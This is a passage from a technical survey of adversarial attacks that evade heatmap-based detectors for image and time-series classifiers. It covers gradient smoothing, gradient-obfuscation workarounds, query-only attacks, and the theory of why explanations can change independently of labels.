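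Their own attack, TSEF, changes less of the input. It finds a few connected stretches that strongly affect both the label and the heatmap, then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within them, so the changes are smooth rather than scattered. The table compares TSEF with PGD and an adapted ADV² on transformer classifiers, with TimeX++ as the explanation method. The match score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the heatmap's highest scores fall exactly on the target stretch. LowVar is a synthetic dataset, and ECG contains heart recordings.

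| Attack | LowVar, chosen label | LowVar, heatmap match | ECG, chosen label | ECG, heatmap match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 84.6% | 0.258 | 94.6% | 0.639 |
| ADV² | 79.5% | 0.617 | 93.5% | 0.705 |
| TSEF | 84.8% | 0.845 | 95.1% | 0.713 |

On LowVar, TSEF has a large advantage. Its heatmaps match the target better than those of inputs with random noise within the same budget, which had a match score of 0.786 and almost never produced the chosen label. On the heart recordings, TSEF hardly improves on ADV², and even PGD's score is close. The heatmaps there would give a detector little sign of an attack, whether or not the attacker tried to control them.

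## Getting usable gradients through an explanation method

A joint attack follows the gradient of the heatmap loss, but for a plain gradient heatmap that gradient is usually zero. The heatmap is already a derivative of the class score, so the attacker needs second derivatives to steer it. Leaving aside the absolute value, the gradient of the heatmap loss is

$$\nabla_x \|g(x) - m_t\|_2^2 = 2\,H(x)\,\big(g(x) - m_t\big)$$

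Here $H(x)$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the class score. ReLU units make the score piecewise linear, so its slope is constant within each piece and the Hessian is zero except at the kinks where two pieces meet. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) treats the second derivative of a ReLU as an infinitely narrow spike at the kink, and gradient descent will almost never land exactly there.

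The problem occurs in the one-input network $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$. Its slope, which is the heatmap score here, is 1 when $x$ is between 0 and 1, and 3 when $x$ is above 1. An attacker at $x = 1.1$ who wants a heatmap score of 1 has a heatmap loss of $(3 - 1)^2 = 4$. Moving to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0, but the gradient of the loss at 1.1 is 0, so the attacker cannot use it to tell which way to move.

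If the heatmap explains a probability instead of a raw score, the softmax at the end of the network adds some curvature. But this only changes the weighting of the class scores' gradients, which stay constant within each linear piece of the network.

A designer who overlooks the problem can easily overrate a detector. The heatmap term in the joint attack contributes no gradient, so the attack becomes ordinary PGD. The detector catches the resulting images, and the designer reports that it withstood an adaptive attack.

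### Attacking a smoothed copy of the network

The usual remedy is to replace each ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve, run the attack on this smoothed network, and test the finished image on the original. Softplus and its second derivative are

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big), \qquad \mathrm{softplus}_\beta''(z) = \frac{\beta}{\big(e^{\beta z/2} + e^{-\beta z/2}\big)^2}$$

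The constant β sets how sharply softplus bends, and softplus approaches ReLU as β grows. In the example, the second unit's input is 0.1. With β = 10, the second derivative of softplus at that input is $10/(e^{0.5} + e^{-0.5})^2 \approx 1.97$, while ReLU's is 0. At $x = 1.1$, the smoothed network has a slope of 2.46 and the gradient of the heatmap loss is about 11.5, so gradient descent lowers $x$. Once $x$ is below 1, the original ReLU network gives exactly the score the attacker wanted.

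The attacker has to choose β with some care:

| | ReLU | Softplus, β = 10 | Softplus, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope at 0.1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.99995 |
| Second derivative at 0.1 | 0 | 1.97 | 0.0045 |
| Second derivative at 0 | undefined | 2.5 | 25 |

A low β gives a useful gradient over a wide range, but the smoothed network's heatmap may differ from the real one. Raising β enough to reproduce the real heatmap leaves a useful gradient only close to the kinks. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) raise β from 10 to 100 during the search, which they found slightly better than a fixed value. For a DenseNet they had to raise it from 30 to 300, because at lower values the softplus heatmap did not resemble the ReLU one.

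They used this method to change heatmaps while keeping the classifier's output almost constant. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog so that its heatmap matched a cat's. They attacked 100 ImageNet images for each of six explanation methods. The heatmaps closely resembled their targets, and no labels changed. A joint attack needs the same second derivatives and differs only in its prediction term.

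Ghorbani, Abid and Zou had already used softplus in this way in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They used the smoothed network only to compute the attack's gradient, and the resulting images also disrupted the heatmaps of the original ReLU network.

*Defense Against Explanation Manipulation* (2021) instead used models trained with softplus from the start, because Hessian-based attacks would not work on ReLU models. This makes the test of the defence more meaningful, but the results may not apply to the ReLU networks that most people use.

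Zhang and colleagues keep ReLU itself and replace only its slope during backpropagation. In ADV², the substitute slope is

$$h(z) = \begin{cases} 1 + z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z < 0 \\ z/\sqrt{z^2 + \tau} & z \ge 0 \end{cases}$$

with τ around 0.0001. At $z = 0.1$ this gives 0.995, close to ReLU's slope of 1, and $h$ itself changes at a rate of about 0.1, so the attacker has something to follow. The match is poor within about 0.01 of zero, where $h$ even jumps from 1 down to 0, but this did not stop the attack from working. Zhang and colleagues also tried the sigmoid function, which did much worse. The sigmoid is the slope of softplus with β = 1, so it was probably too smooth.

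Zhang and colleagues had to fix a second vanishing gradient, in the prediction loss. During an attack on gradient heatmaps, the classifier's probability for the wrong class can get so close to 1 that it rounds to 1, and the loss goes flat. They therefore aim for a probability slightly below 1, drawn at random from a range that starts at 0.95–1 and narrows to 0.99–1.

### CAM, integrated gradients and heatmap predictors

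An attacker can backpropagate through a CAM heatmap without smoothing, because the heatmap is a weighted sum of activations with fixed weights. In Grad-CAM, the weights are themselves gradients and hardly change when the image changes slightly, but Zhang and colleagues found that the changes in the activations were enough for the attack.

Layer-wise relevance propagation is also fairly easy to attack. Its rules do not depend explicitly on ReLU's second derivative, and Dombrowski and colleagues found that gradually sharpening softplus did not speed up their attack on it.

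Integrated gradients has the same second-derivative problem as the plain gradient. It also takes a lot of computation, because at every step the attacker has to differentiate through all the points on the path from the baseline to the image. Dombrowski and colleagues used 30 points and 500 steps, or 15,000 gradient calculations per image, each of which they had to differentiate again. Ghorbani and colleagues used 100 points and 300 steps, or 30,000 calculations. This slows down an attacker with a good graphics card but offers little protection.

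RTS heatmaps come directly from a trained network, in which an encoder extracts features from the image and a second part turns them into a mask. Zhang and colleagues found that comparing only the final masks often failed to guide the search, even though heatmaps produced this way should be easy to attack. They added a loss that pulls the encoder's features for the attacked image towards those for the target class. With this extra term, they could match RTS heatmaps more closely than those of any other method they tested.

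### Heatmaps that come from an optimisation

MASK is the hardest of the four methods in ADV² to attack, because it finds each heatmap by solving an optimisation problem. Let $\ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$ be the function that MASK minimises for image $x$. The attacker then has one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_x\; \ell_{\text{prd}}\big(f(x), t\big) + \lambda\,\|m_*(x) - m_t\|_2^2 \quad \text{where} \quad m_*(x) = \arg\min_m\, \ell_{\text{map}}(m; x)$$

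Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the image would take far too long. Zhang and colleagues keep a running estimate of the mask instead:

1. Start with the clean image and the mask that MASK produces for it.
2. Improve the mask estimate with a few gradient steps on MASK's own objective, holding the image fixed.
3. Look ahead by calculating where a few more such steps would take the mask, and keep track of how that result depends on the image.
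4. Change the image to lower the prediction loss, then change it again to bring the look-ahead mask closer to the target.
5. Repeat from step 2. Every 50 rounds, discard the estimate and run MASK in full on the current image, because the estimate drifts away from the true mask.

The lookahead supplies a gradient by making the heatmap loss depend on the image. Suppose the image $x$ and the mask $m$ are single numbers, both now equal to 1, and MASK minimises $\frac{1}{2}(m - x)^2$, so the best mask always equals $x$. The attacker wants a mask of 0. With the current estimate held fixed, the heatmap loss is $m^2 = 1$, which does not depend on $x$. One lookahead step of size 0.5 changes the mask to $0.5m + 0.5x$, and the square of that has a derivative of 1 with respect to $x$. The true derivative, from $x^2$, is 2. The estimate is half as large but has the right sign, so the attacker correctly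 lowers $x$.

The attack runs for 1,000 rounds, with four gradient steps on the mask in each round. It succeeded almost as often as the attacks on the other explanation methods, so the difficulty of differentiating MASK did little to protect the system.

### Detectors that block gradients

The detector can block the gradient even when the explanation method does not. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on unusable gradients. They broke six completely and one partially. None was a heatmap detector, so the claims below about particular detectors are inferred from how those detectors work, not measured.

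Their first method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the defence unchanged to calculate its output, but uses a smooth approximation of the part that has no useful gradient when calculating gradients. For a defence that denoises the image, the approximation can crudely assume that denoising leaves the image unchanged, because the denoised image is close to the original. BPDA would be a natural first attempt against EXPLAINER's denoising step.

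Athalye and colleagues warn against using the approximation for the output as well, which in their experience was much less effective or failed altogether. The attacks that use softplus throughout the search do this, so testing the finished image on the original network is essential.

For random defences they use expectation over transformation (EOT). A single gradient reflects one random draw and may be useless for the next, so the attacker averages over several:

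$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[s(x, r)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla_x\, s(x, r_k)$$

Here $r$ is the defence's randomness and $s$ is the score the attacker wants to lower. Averaging over ten draws of $r$ per step was enough against one defence that switched off random neurons. The same averaging should work against PASA's random noise.

These are three of the defences they attacked, all with an L∞ budget of 0.031:

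| Defence | What blocks the gradient | Remedy | Accuracy in the designers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (each brightness becomes a row of ones and zeros) | Hard steps | Substitute gradient | 50% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | Averaging | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards more typical ones) | A long chain of calculations | Substitute gradient | 46% | 9% |

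The second defence's designers had dismissed an attack over many random choices as "computationally impossible". The methods worked less well against Defense-GAN, which replaces the image with a similar one from a generator network. Attacks using the substitute gradient succeeded only 45% of the time against it.

An attacker can differentiate through leave-one-out heatmaps even though they are made by switching pixels off, because each score is the difference between two differentiable outputs of the network. The main problem is the amount of computation, since every step of the attack needs a new set of network runs. An attacker could reduce this by using a different random sample of pixels at each step. The IQR is also awkward, because its gradient passes only through the few scores that determine the two percentiles. The standard deviation involves every score and could serve as a smoother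 substitute.

An attacker can differentiate sampled SHAP scores, although Fidel and colleagues described the computation as not differentiable. Once the attacker fixes which altered inputs to sample, each score is a fixed weighted sum of the network's outputs on those inputs, so it has an ordinary gradient. Averaging over several samples would deal with the randomness.

Their detector may allow an even simpler approach. It explains the classifier's last layer, which is linear before the softmax. For a linear layer with a single baseline, neuron $i$ has a Shapley value for class $c$ of exactly

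$$w_{i,c}\,(a_i - b_i)$$

where $a_i$ is its activation, $b_i$ is its baseline activation and $w_{i,c}$ is its weight. An attacker could run the real SHAP code to check each image and use this formula for the gradient. If the detector explains probabilities instead of raw scores, the formula is only approximate, but a substitute gradient does not have to be exact.

Gradient-based attacks need a smooth replacement for hard thresholds. For example, the number of top $k$ pixels that two heatmaps share is a whole number, which does not respond to small changes. Ghorbani and colleagues track the total score of the pixels that were originally in the top $k$. They lower this total to disrupt the heatmap, while an attacker who wants to preserve the heatmap would keep it high. *Certified Interpretability Robustness for Class Activation Mapping* (2023) refines this by using the smooth total to guide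 the search and the actual count to choose which image to keep. An attacker can likewise use a real detector's accept-or-reject decision to select images.

Athalye and colleagues list several signs that an attack has failed because of bad gradients: a one-step attack beats an iterative one, a query-only attack beats one with full access, random search finds adversarial images that gradient descent misses, or allowing larger perturbations does not help. Success should also reach 100% when the perturbation size is unlimited. Against a heatmap detector, an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a clean photograph of the target class, which would normally have the right label and a normal heatmap. If a joint attack on the classifier and detector still fails without a limit, the fault is in the attack.

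### Attacks that only send queries

An attacker who cannot see the weights has no gradients to repair. QuScore, which Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Microbial Genetic Algorithm-based Black-box Attack against Interpretable Deep Learning Systems*, introduce, starts from a joint attack on a different classifier that the attacker controls. This attack keeps the heatmap close to the original and confines the changes to edges in the image that lie within the highlighted region. It produces a population of candidates, which a genetic algorithm then adapts to the real target:

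1. Pick two candidates at random and query the target to see which has the higher loss on the true label. Call that one the winner.
2. Make a new candidate by taking each pixel's perturbation from the winner with probability 0.7 and otherwise from the loser.
3. Flip the sign of a few perturbations, each with probability 0.0001.
4. Query the target. Stop if it gives a wrong label, and otherwise replace the loser with the new candidate and repeat.

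The score used to pick the winner contains no heatmap term. The heatmap stays similar because the starting candidates already have suitable heatmaps and the algorithm mostly recombines those candidates. Abdukhamidov and colleagues argue that using a loser as one parent also helps, because always breeding from the strongest candidates makes the attack more visible in the heatmap.

QuScore changed the label in 95% to 100% of cases, with about 150 queries on average, across four classifiers and two explanation methods. Abdukhamidov, Abuhamad and colleagues (2023), in *Unveiling Vulnerabilities in Interpretable Deep Learning Systems with Query-Efficient Black-box Attacks*, give more detail for a version tested on CAM with 1,000 ImageNet images:

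| Attacker's own classifier | Target | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-169 | 99% | 210 |
| DenseNet-169 | ResNet-50 | 100% | 189 |

These success rates count only wrong labels. The search stops at the first wrong label without checking the heatmap, so the rates do not measure how many images would pass a detector. The low query counts also depend on a good substitute classifier, and here both classifiers had been trained on ImageNet. The algorithm uses an explanation method to make its starting candidates, but the attacker has to guess which one the target uses. A wrong guess could make the heatmaps less convincing.

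AttaXAI works on the heatmap directly. Vitrack Tamam, Lapid and Sipper (2022), in *Foiling Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, assume that the system returns its heatmap along with its class scores. AttaXAI adds random noise to the current image $n$ times, queries each noisy copy $z_k$, and estimates the gradient from the losses $L(z_k)$:

$$\nabla L \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{k=1}^{n} L(z_k)\,(z_k - x)$$

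The gradient estimate is weighted towards copies with a high loss, so the attacker steps the other way. This also avoids the problem of the vanishing second derivative. In the one-input network, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 around $x = 1.1$ puts about one copy in six on the other side of the kink, where the heatmap score is different. The average loss over the copies therefore changes smoothly with $x$, even though the loss itself is flat at $x = 1.1$.

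Vitrack Tamam and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries per image and tested five explanation methods on 100 pairs of images for each model and dataset. They could make one image's heatmap resemble another's while barely changing the class scores. A joint attack would replace the term that preserves the class scores with a loss that favors the wrong label. Access to the heatmaps may be a bigger obstacle than the query budget, because a detector can work without showing them to the user.

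eXIAA (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) is a more recent query-only attack that needs no iterative search. It first finds the classifier's second choice for an image, such as "cat" for a photograph of a dog. It then takes an image that the classifier very confidently labels as a cat, uses the cat image's heatmap to find the most important pixels, and blends those pixels faintly into the dog photograph. The table compares the heatmap change from blending in the top 20% of positively scored pixels at 6% strength with the change from random noise. Each change is a percentage of the original heatmap's total score, so it can exceed 100%.

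| Explanation method | ResNet-18, eXIAA | ResNet-18, noise | Vision transformer, eXIAA | Vision transformer, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68.9% | 58.3% | 84.7% | 49.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.5% | 63.0% | 76.8% | 33.1% |
| DeepLIFT SHAP (a faster approximation of SHAP) | 66.9% | 58.1% | 129.3% | 68.7% |

The classifier's confidence changed by only 2 to 3.5 percentage points on average. Pesce and colleagues say eXIAA significantly outperforms noise at equal strength, which is clearly true for the transformer. On ResNet-18 the advantage is small, and with only the top 1% of pixels, noise changed the heatmap more for two of the three explanation methods.

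eXIAA is not a joint attack, because it aims to leave the label unchanged and make the heatmap different. Someone trying to evade a heatmap detector needs the reverse. Used against such a detector, eXIAA would be more likely to make it reject a correctly classified photograph.

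## Why a heatmap can change independently of the label

A joint attack works only if the attacker can change the label without disturbing the heatmap, or repair the heatmap afterwards while keeping the new label. Most research on how easily explanations change did not study detectors, but it suggests that heatmaps and labels are only loosely linked, and that any fragility in an explanation method also affects a detector that uses it.

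### Changing the heatmap while the label stays fixed

Ghorbani and colleagues tested how much a small change to an image can alter its heatmap without changing the classifier's label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small convolutional network, classified correctly. They attacked heatmaps from plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a relative of LRP that scores each pixel by comparison with a reference image. Because they scaled every heatmap so that its scores added up to 1, multiplying all the scores by the same factor did not count as a change.

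One attack lowered the scores of the top pixels, a second moved the heatmap's centre of mass as far as possible, and a third, targeted attack raised the scores inside a chosen region. Each attack changed the image in steps, then kept the version with the most altered heatmap among those that still had the original label. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it for all three explanation methods. The classifier still labelled the image "trailer truck".

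Ghorbani and colleagues measured the damage across all 512 images using the rank correlation between the two heatmaps and the share of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels that stayed in the top 1,000. The first two attacks did far more damage than random noise on both measures, but noise also changed the heatmaps substantially. When the researchers randomly shifted every pixel up or down by 8 brightness steps, less than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed there on average, for every explanation method. Two unrelated heatmaps would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels, since each image has about 50,000 pixels.

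The noise scrambled local detail but did not substantially change the overall shape of the heatmap. This probably wouldn't affect a detector that checks whether the highlights fall on the main object, but it might affect one that compares exact lists of top pixels.

Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three methods to attack, and CIFAR-10 images were harder to attack than ImageNet ones. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the difference between datasets to the number of pixels. They illustrate this with a model of a single unit, $f(x) = g(w^\top x)$, where $w$ is a list of weights and $g$ is a smooth curve. If the attacker moves each pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient score of any pixel is approximately

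$$\varepsilon\,\|w\|_1\,\frac{g''(w^\top x)}{g'(w^\top x)}$$

Here $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all equal and $w$ has length 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph. The same ε then has seven times as much effect on the photograph as on the CIFAR-10 image.

The model explains why large images are more fragile, but not how a heatmap gets rearranged. Every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, so the scaled heatmap stays the same. Moving the highlights from a truck to a cloud requires at least two units with different weights.

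In the one-unit model, the direction that disturbs the heatmap most is also the direction that changes the output most. Ghorbani and colleagues show that this is no longer true with two layers. They also measured the angle between the two directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that they can be at right angles. This is less surprising than it sounds, because two random directions in 3,072 dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles. But a joint attacker only needs the two directions not to be strongly aligned, so that a step can change the heatmap greatly while barely changing the prediction.

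They also warn against concluding that the explanation methods are broken. A plain gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both the original and altered images. The heatmaps differ because that sensitivity differs, even though the images are nearly identical. Computing the same heatmap more precisely therefore doesn't help a defender.

### Curved surfaces of constant output

In one demonstration of the targeted attack described earlier, Dombrowski and colleagues made the heatmap spell out a sentence saying that someone had manipulated the explanation. The classifier's output changed by a median of only about 0.001. Most of the tests used the VGG-16 network, and three other architectures gave similar results.

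They explain this geometrically. The images to which the classifier gives exactly the same score for its predicted class form a surface, much as the points at one altitude form a contour line on a map. Moving along this surface does not change the score, so the gradient is perpendicular to the surface and turns wherever the surface bends. An attacker can therefore change the gradient without changing the score by moving an image along a bend in the surface.

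Suppose an image has two pixels and the contour is a circle of radius 0.1. At the rightmost point of the circle, the gradient points in the direction (1, 0), so the heatmap gives all the credit to the first pixel. If the attacker moves 0.05 along the circle, the gradient turns by 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. The second pixel's score rises from nothing to more than half of the first pixel's, and the output is exactly the same. On a larger circle, the same move does much less:

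| Radius of the contour | Turn after a move of 0.05 | New direction of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3° | (1.000, 0.005) |
| 1 | 2.9° | (0.999, 0.050) |
| 0.1 | 29° | (0.878, 0.479) |

Dombrowski and colleagues prove a general version for smooth networks. Let $n$ be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let $p$ and $q$ be two nearby images with the same output. Then, provided that the gradient does not get too close to zero,

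$$\|n(p) - n(q)\| \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(p, q)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the images along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the strongest curvature in the area. A circle of radius 0.1 has a curvature of 1/0.1 = 10, so the bound for the example is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. The actual change is 0.495.

The path along a winding surface can be much longer than the straight line between two images. Images that look the same to a person can therefore be far apart along the surface, which is the distance that matters for the heatmap. In a ReLU network, the surface consists of flat pieces that meet at kinks, where the curvature is infinite. The theorem covers the softplus version of the network. Lowering β reduces that version's curvature, which is the reasoning behind smoothing as a defence.

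The bound limits how much the heatmap can change, so high curvature allows a large change but does not guarantee one. Dombrowski and colleagues infer the high curvature from the success of their attack. The theorem applies only to plain gradients, but they expect something similar to hold for methods such as LRP because those were just as easy to manipulate in their experiments.

With only two pixels, an attacker who keeps the output fixed can move along just one line, but a 224 by 224 colour photograph has 150,528 input values. Keeping all 1,000 ImageNet class scores fixed removes at most 1,000 directions of movement. Fixing a heatmap with one score per pixel removes about 50,000 more, which still leaves nearly 100,000. This suggests that an attacker has enough freedom to control both the output and the heatmap. However, the count ignores the perturbation budget, so it does not prove that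 a suitable image exists nearby.

In both studies, the label stayed correct. A joint attacker would first change the input until it is misclassified, then use the same freedom to keep changing it, without losing the wrong label, until the heatmap looks normal.

### Wrong labels with unrelated heatmaps

In a more direct test, Zhang and colleagues picked a wrong label and a target heatmap independently at random, then used ADV² to look for an image that produced both. If a heatmap depended closely on the label, an attacker who forced a particular wrong label would have little choice over the heatmap.

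In one version, the target heatmap was a solid rectangle or circle at a random position, with scores of 1 inside and 0 outside. These are the results on ResNet, with distances measured per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Explanation method | Chosen wrong label | Distance from the original heatmap | Distance from the target heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 100% | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| CAM | 100% | 0.50 | 0.04 |
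| MASK | 99% | 0.42 | 0.15 |
| RTS | 100% | 0.49 | 0.07 |

The attack controlled the label as well as it had when it aimed for the original image's heatmap. For CAM and RTS, it also produced heatmaps very close to an arbitrary shape. It did much worse with plain gradients, where the heatmap ended up 0.10 from its target, about as far as an ordinary PGD attack moves a gradient heatmap from the original. A solid shape is probably an especially hard target for plain gradients, whose heatmaps are usually grainy.

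The other version used more realistic target heatmaps, which Zhang and colleagues took from clean images of a class other than the chosen wrong label. For example, a photograph of a dog might get the label "cat" and a heatmap like that of a truck photograph. The attack produced the chosen label every time, with an average confidence of at least 0.99, and the resulting heatmaps closely resembled the targets.

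"Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire" concludes that the classifier and the explanation method are only partly aligned, and calls the difference the "prediction-interpretation gap". It suggests that the gap arises because each explanation method captures one aspect of what the classifier does. MASK, for example, ignores what happens between the input and the output.

RTS is the extreme case, because its trained network predicts heatmaps without using the classifier. The attacker is in effect fooling two separate networks, the classifier and the heatmap predictor, which may be why ADV² could match RTS heatmaps so closely.

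Zhang and colleagues speculate that this is the cause. One piece of evidence for it is that an image with a normal heatmap under one explanation method often has an abnormal one under another. That should not happen if each heatmap fully explained the prediction.

### When the heatmap has to change

The strongest case for heatmap detectors comes from explanation methods whose scores add up to the change in the output. Integrated gradients has this property, called completeness, so its heatmap must change whenever the output does.

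Let $x_0$ be the clean image, $x$ the attacked one, and $m_c$ the integrated-gradients heatmap for class $c$, computed from the same baseline for both images. Then

$$\begin{aligned} f_c(x) - f_c(x_0) &= \sum_i \big(m_{c,i}(x) - m_{c,i}(x_0)\big) \\ &\le \sum_i \big|m_{c,i}(x) - m_{c,i}(x_0)\big| = \|m_c(x) - m_c(x_0)\|_1 \end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from completeness, since the baseline's score cancels out. The second holds because a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values of its terms. For example, if an attacker raises the probability of "cat" from 0.05 to 0.95, the scores in the cat heatmap must change by at least 0.90 in total.

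Zhang and colleagues prove a closely related result as Proposition 1 of the ADV² paper. They use the clean image as the baseline, so the heatmap of the attacked image represents the change between the two heatmaps. They acknowledge that the bound creates a conflict between the attacker's two goals.

Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, build a stronger argument on the same property. They contend that hiding an attack from a heatmap had looked easy because earlier researchers compared heatmaps for one class only. An attack lowers the score of the true class $y$ and raises that of the wrong class $t$, so they measure both heatmaps:

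$$D(x_0, x) = \tfrac12\Big(\|m_y(x) - m_y(x_0)\|_1 + \|m_t(x) - m_t(x_0)\|_1\Big)$$

They prove that every successful attack satisfies

$$D(x_0, x) \ge \tfrac12\big(f_y(x_0) - f_t(x_0)\big)$$

The proof applies the previous bound twice. The heatmap for $t$ must change by at least $f_t(x) - f_t(x_0)$, and the heatmap for $y$ by at least $f_y(x_0) - f_y(x)$. These bounds add up to the clean image's margin, $f_y(x_0) - f_t(x_0)$, plus $f_t(x) - f_y(x)$. The last difference cannot be negative, because the classifier predicts $t$ for $x$.

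The right-hand side does not contain ε, so an attacker cannot get $D$ below it by using a larger perturbation budget. Boopathy and colleagues tried to reach this bound with an attack that minimises $D$ while keeping the wrong label. The bound was fairly tight on small networks, where the median discrepancy was 9.8 for MNIST and 4.4 for CIFAR-10, against median bounds of 8.1 and 3.5.

They also show how a one-class comparison can mislead. In one example, they attacked a photograph of a monkey so that the classifier labelled it "fish" and the CAM heatmap for "monkey" stayed close to the original, but the heatmap for "fish" changed even more than under ordinary PGD. Across CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet, enlarging the budget reduced the one-class CAM discrepancy about three times as fast as the two-class one. Whether they compared one class or two mattered much less for integrated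 gradients, the most resistant method overall. But they could test it only on MNIST and CIFAR-10, because the attack on the larger photographs would have taken more than 200 hours.

The mathematics is correct, so no successful attack can leave both heatmaps unchanged. This does not mean that a detector can detect the change, because the bound compares the attacked image with its clean original, which a deployed detector never sees. A defender who had the original would not need a heatmap, because they could classify the original and see that its label was different.

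A detector can make its own comparison image, as EXPLAINER does by denoising, but the guarantee still doesn't help. Under the bound, the heatmap must change at least as much as the output does between the input and the comparison image. This guaranteed change is zero if the output stays the same, and if the output changes, the defender can find that out by comparing the outputs directly.

The bound also compares heatmaps for the *same* class, while a detector looks at whichever class the classifier predicts. The following made-up heatmaps have three pixels, and each class score is the sum of its heatmap:

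| Image | Heatmap for "dog" | Dog score | Heatmap for "cat" | Cat score | What the detector sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 1 | (4, 1, 0) |
| Attacked | (1, 1, 0) | 2 | (4, 1, 0) | 5 | (4, 1, 0) |

The dog heatmap changes by 3 and the cat heatmap by 4, so $D$ is 3.5, which is above the lower bound of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. Yet the detector receives the same heatmap before and after the attack, because it uses the one for "dog" before and the one for "cat" after. ADV² targets this comparison between the heatmaps of two different labels, so its success does not contradict Boopathy and colleagues' theorem.

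Scaling can also hide the required change. Suppose an attack turns the cat heatmap (0.06, 0.03, 0.01) into (0.54, 0.27, 0.09). The cat probability rises from 0.10 to 0.90, and the scores change by 0.80 in total, the least that the bound allows. If the detector scales each heatmap to add up to 1, both become (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Zhang and colleagues point out that even without scaling, the change an attack requires may be much smaller than the change needed to detect it.

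Boopathy and colleagues recognise part of the problem, which is that a defender does not know which wrong class the attacker has chosen. They therefore replace the second term of $D$ with an average over all the other classes, weighted by their probabilities. They then use this measure to train a more robust classifier, which is a better use for it because the clean image is available during training.

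### False alarms from harmless changes

Fragile heatmaps can also cause false positives when there is no attack. Compression, sensor noise or a slightly different crop can change the heatmap of a correctly classified image, and the detector may then reject the image.

A small shift in the scores can cause many more errors. In the earlier numerical example, a threshold of 2.33 rejected 1% of clean images. If noise raises their mean score from 0 to 1, the same threshold rejects 9%. Raising the threshold to 3.33 brings this back to 1%, but lowers the detection rate for ordinary attacks from 95% to 75%.

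How often this happens depends on the explanation method and the data. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, measured how far heatmaps and other lists of feature scores move under small changes that are not attacks. If Δ is the average distance between the explanations before and after the change, their reliability index is

$$\mathrm{ERI} = \frac{1}{1 + \Delta}$$

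For integrated gradients on CIFAR-10 with small Gaussian noise, the index was 0.992, which means an average distance of 0.008. For the same method on brain recordings, phone movement data and electricity demand, the index was about 0.5 because the distance was close to 1.0. SHAP and DeepLIFT gave mostly similar results on those datasets.

These figures need some caution because distances between heatmaps depend on the scale of the scores, and Sengupta and colleagues say that results for images are not directly comparable with the others. One distance they report, for SHAP after a model update, is also negative, which is impossible under their own definition. The CIFAR-10 result is still the most relevant to image detectors, and it suggests that noise need not cause many false alarms. It also fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that small images are less fragile.

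But stability under noise is not enough to make an explanation method useful for detection. Bhusal and colleagues found that the spread of integrated-gradients scores on CIFAR-10 did not change significantly under PGD attacks either. A detector that relies on a heatmap feature this stable will raise few false alarms, but it will also catch few attacks.

The evidence from network security is less reassuring. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, studied classifiers that detect phishing links and malicious traffic. One was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. They attacked it with ZOO, a query-only method that estimates gradients by changing one feature at a time. The output of a decision tree is constant over whole regions of the input, so the estimated gradients were mostly zero and the attack moved in nearly random directions. On three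 of the four datasets, it lowered XGBoost's average accuracy by 2.5 percentage points or less. (A random-search attack did far more damage, so the classifier was not actually robust.)

These failed attacks are a reasonable stand-in for harmless noise, and they still disturbed the SHAP scores. Rajhans and Khawarev summarise the effect with a stability index. If $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP scores at budget ε, the index is

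$$\mathrm{ESI} = 1 - \frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}} \int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}} \frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\, d\varepsilon$$

If the explanation scores changed in proportion to the budget, the index would be 0.5. For XGBoost it was between 0.056 and 0.159. The ten budgets tested ranged from 0 to 0.30 standard deviations. With those budgets, the formula gives 0.056 if the scores reach their maximum change at the smallest nonzero budget, 0.033. So on at least one dataset, a tiny change in the traffic disturbed the explanation about as much as one nine times larger.

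The index divides by the largest change for the same classifier, so it measures how early the disturbance begins rather than how large it is. Rajhans and Khawarev acknowledge this, and that each value comes from a single run. Neither they nor Sengupta and colleagues ran a detector on the SHAP scores, so neither study measured the actual rate of false alarms.

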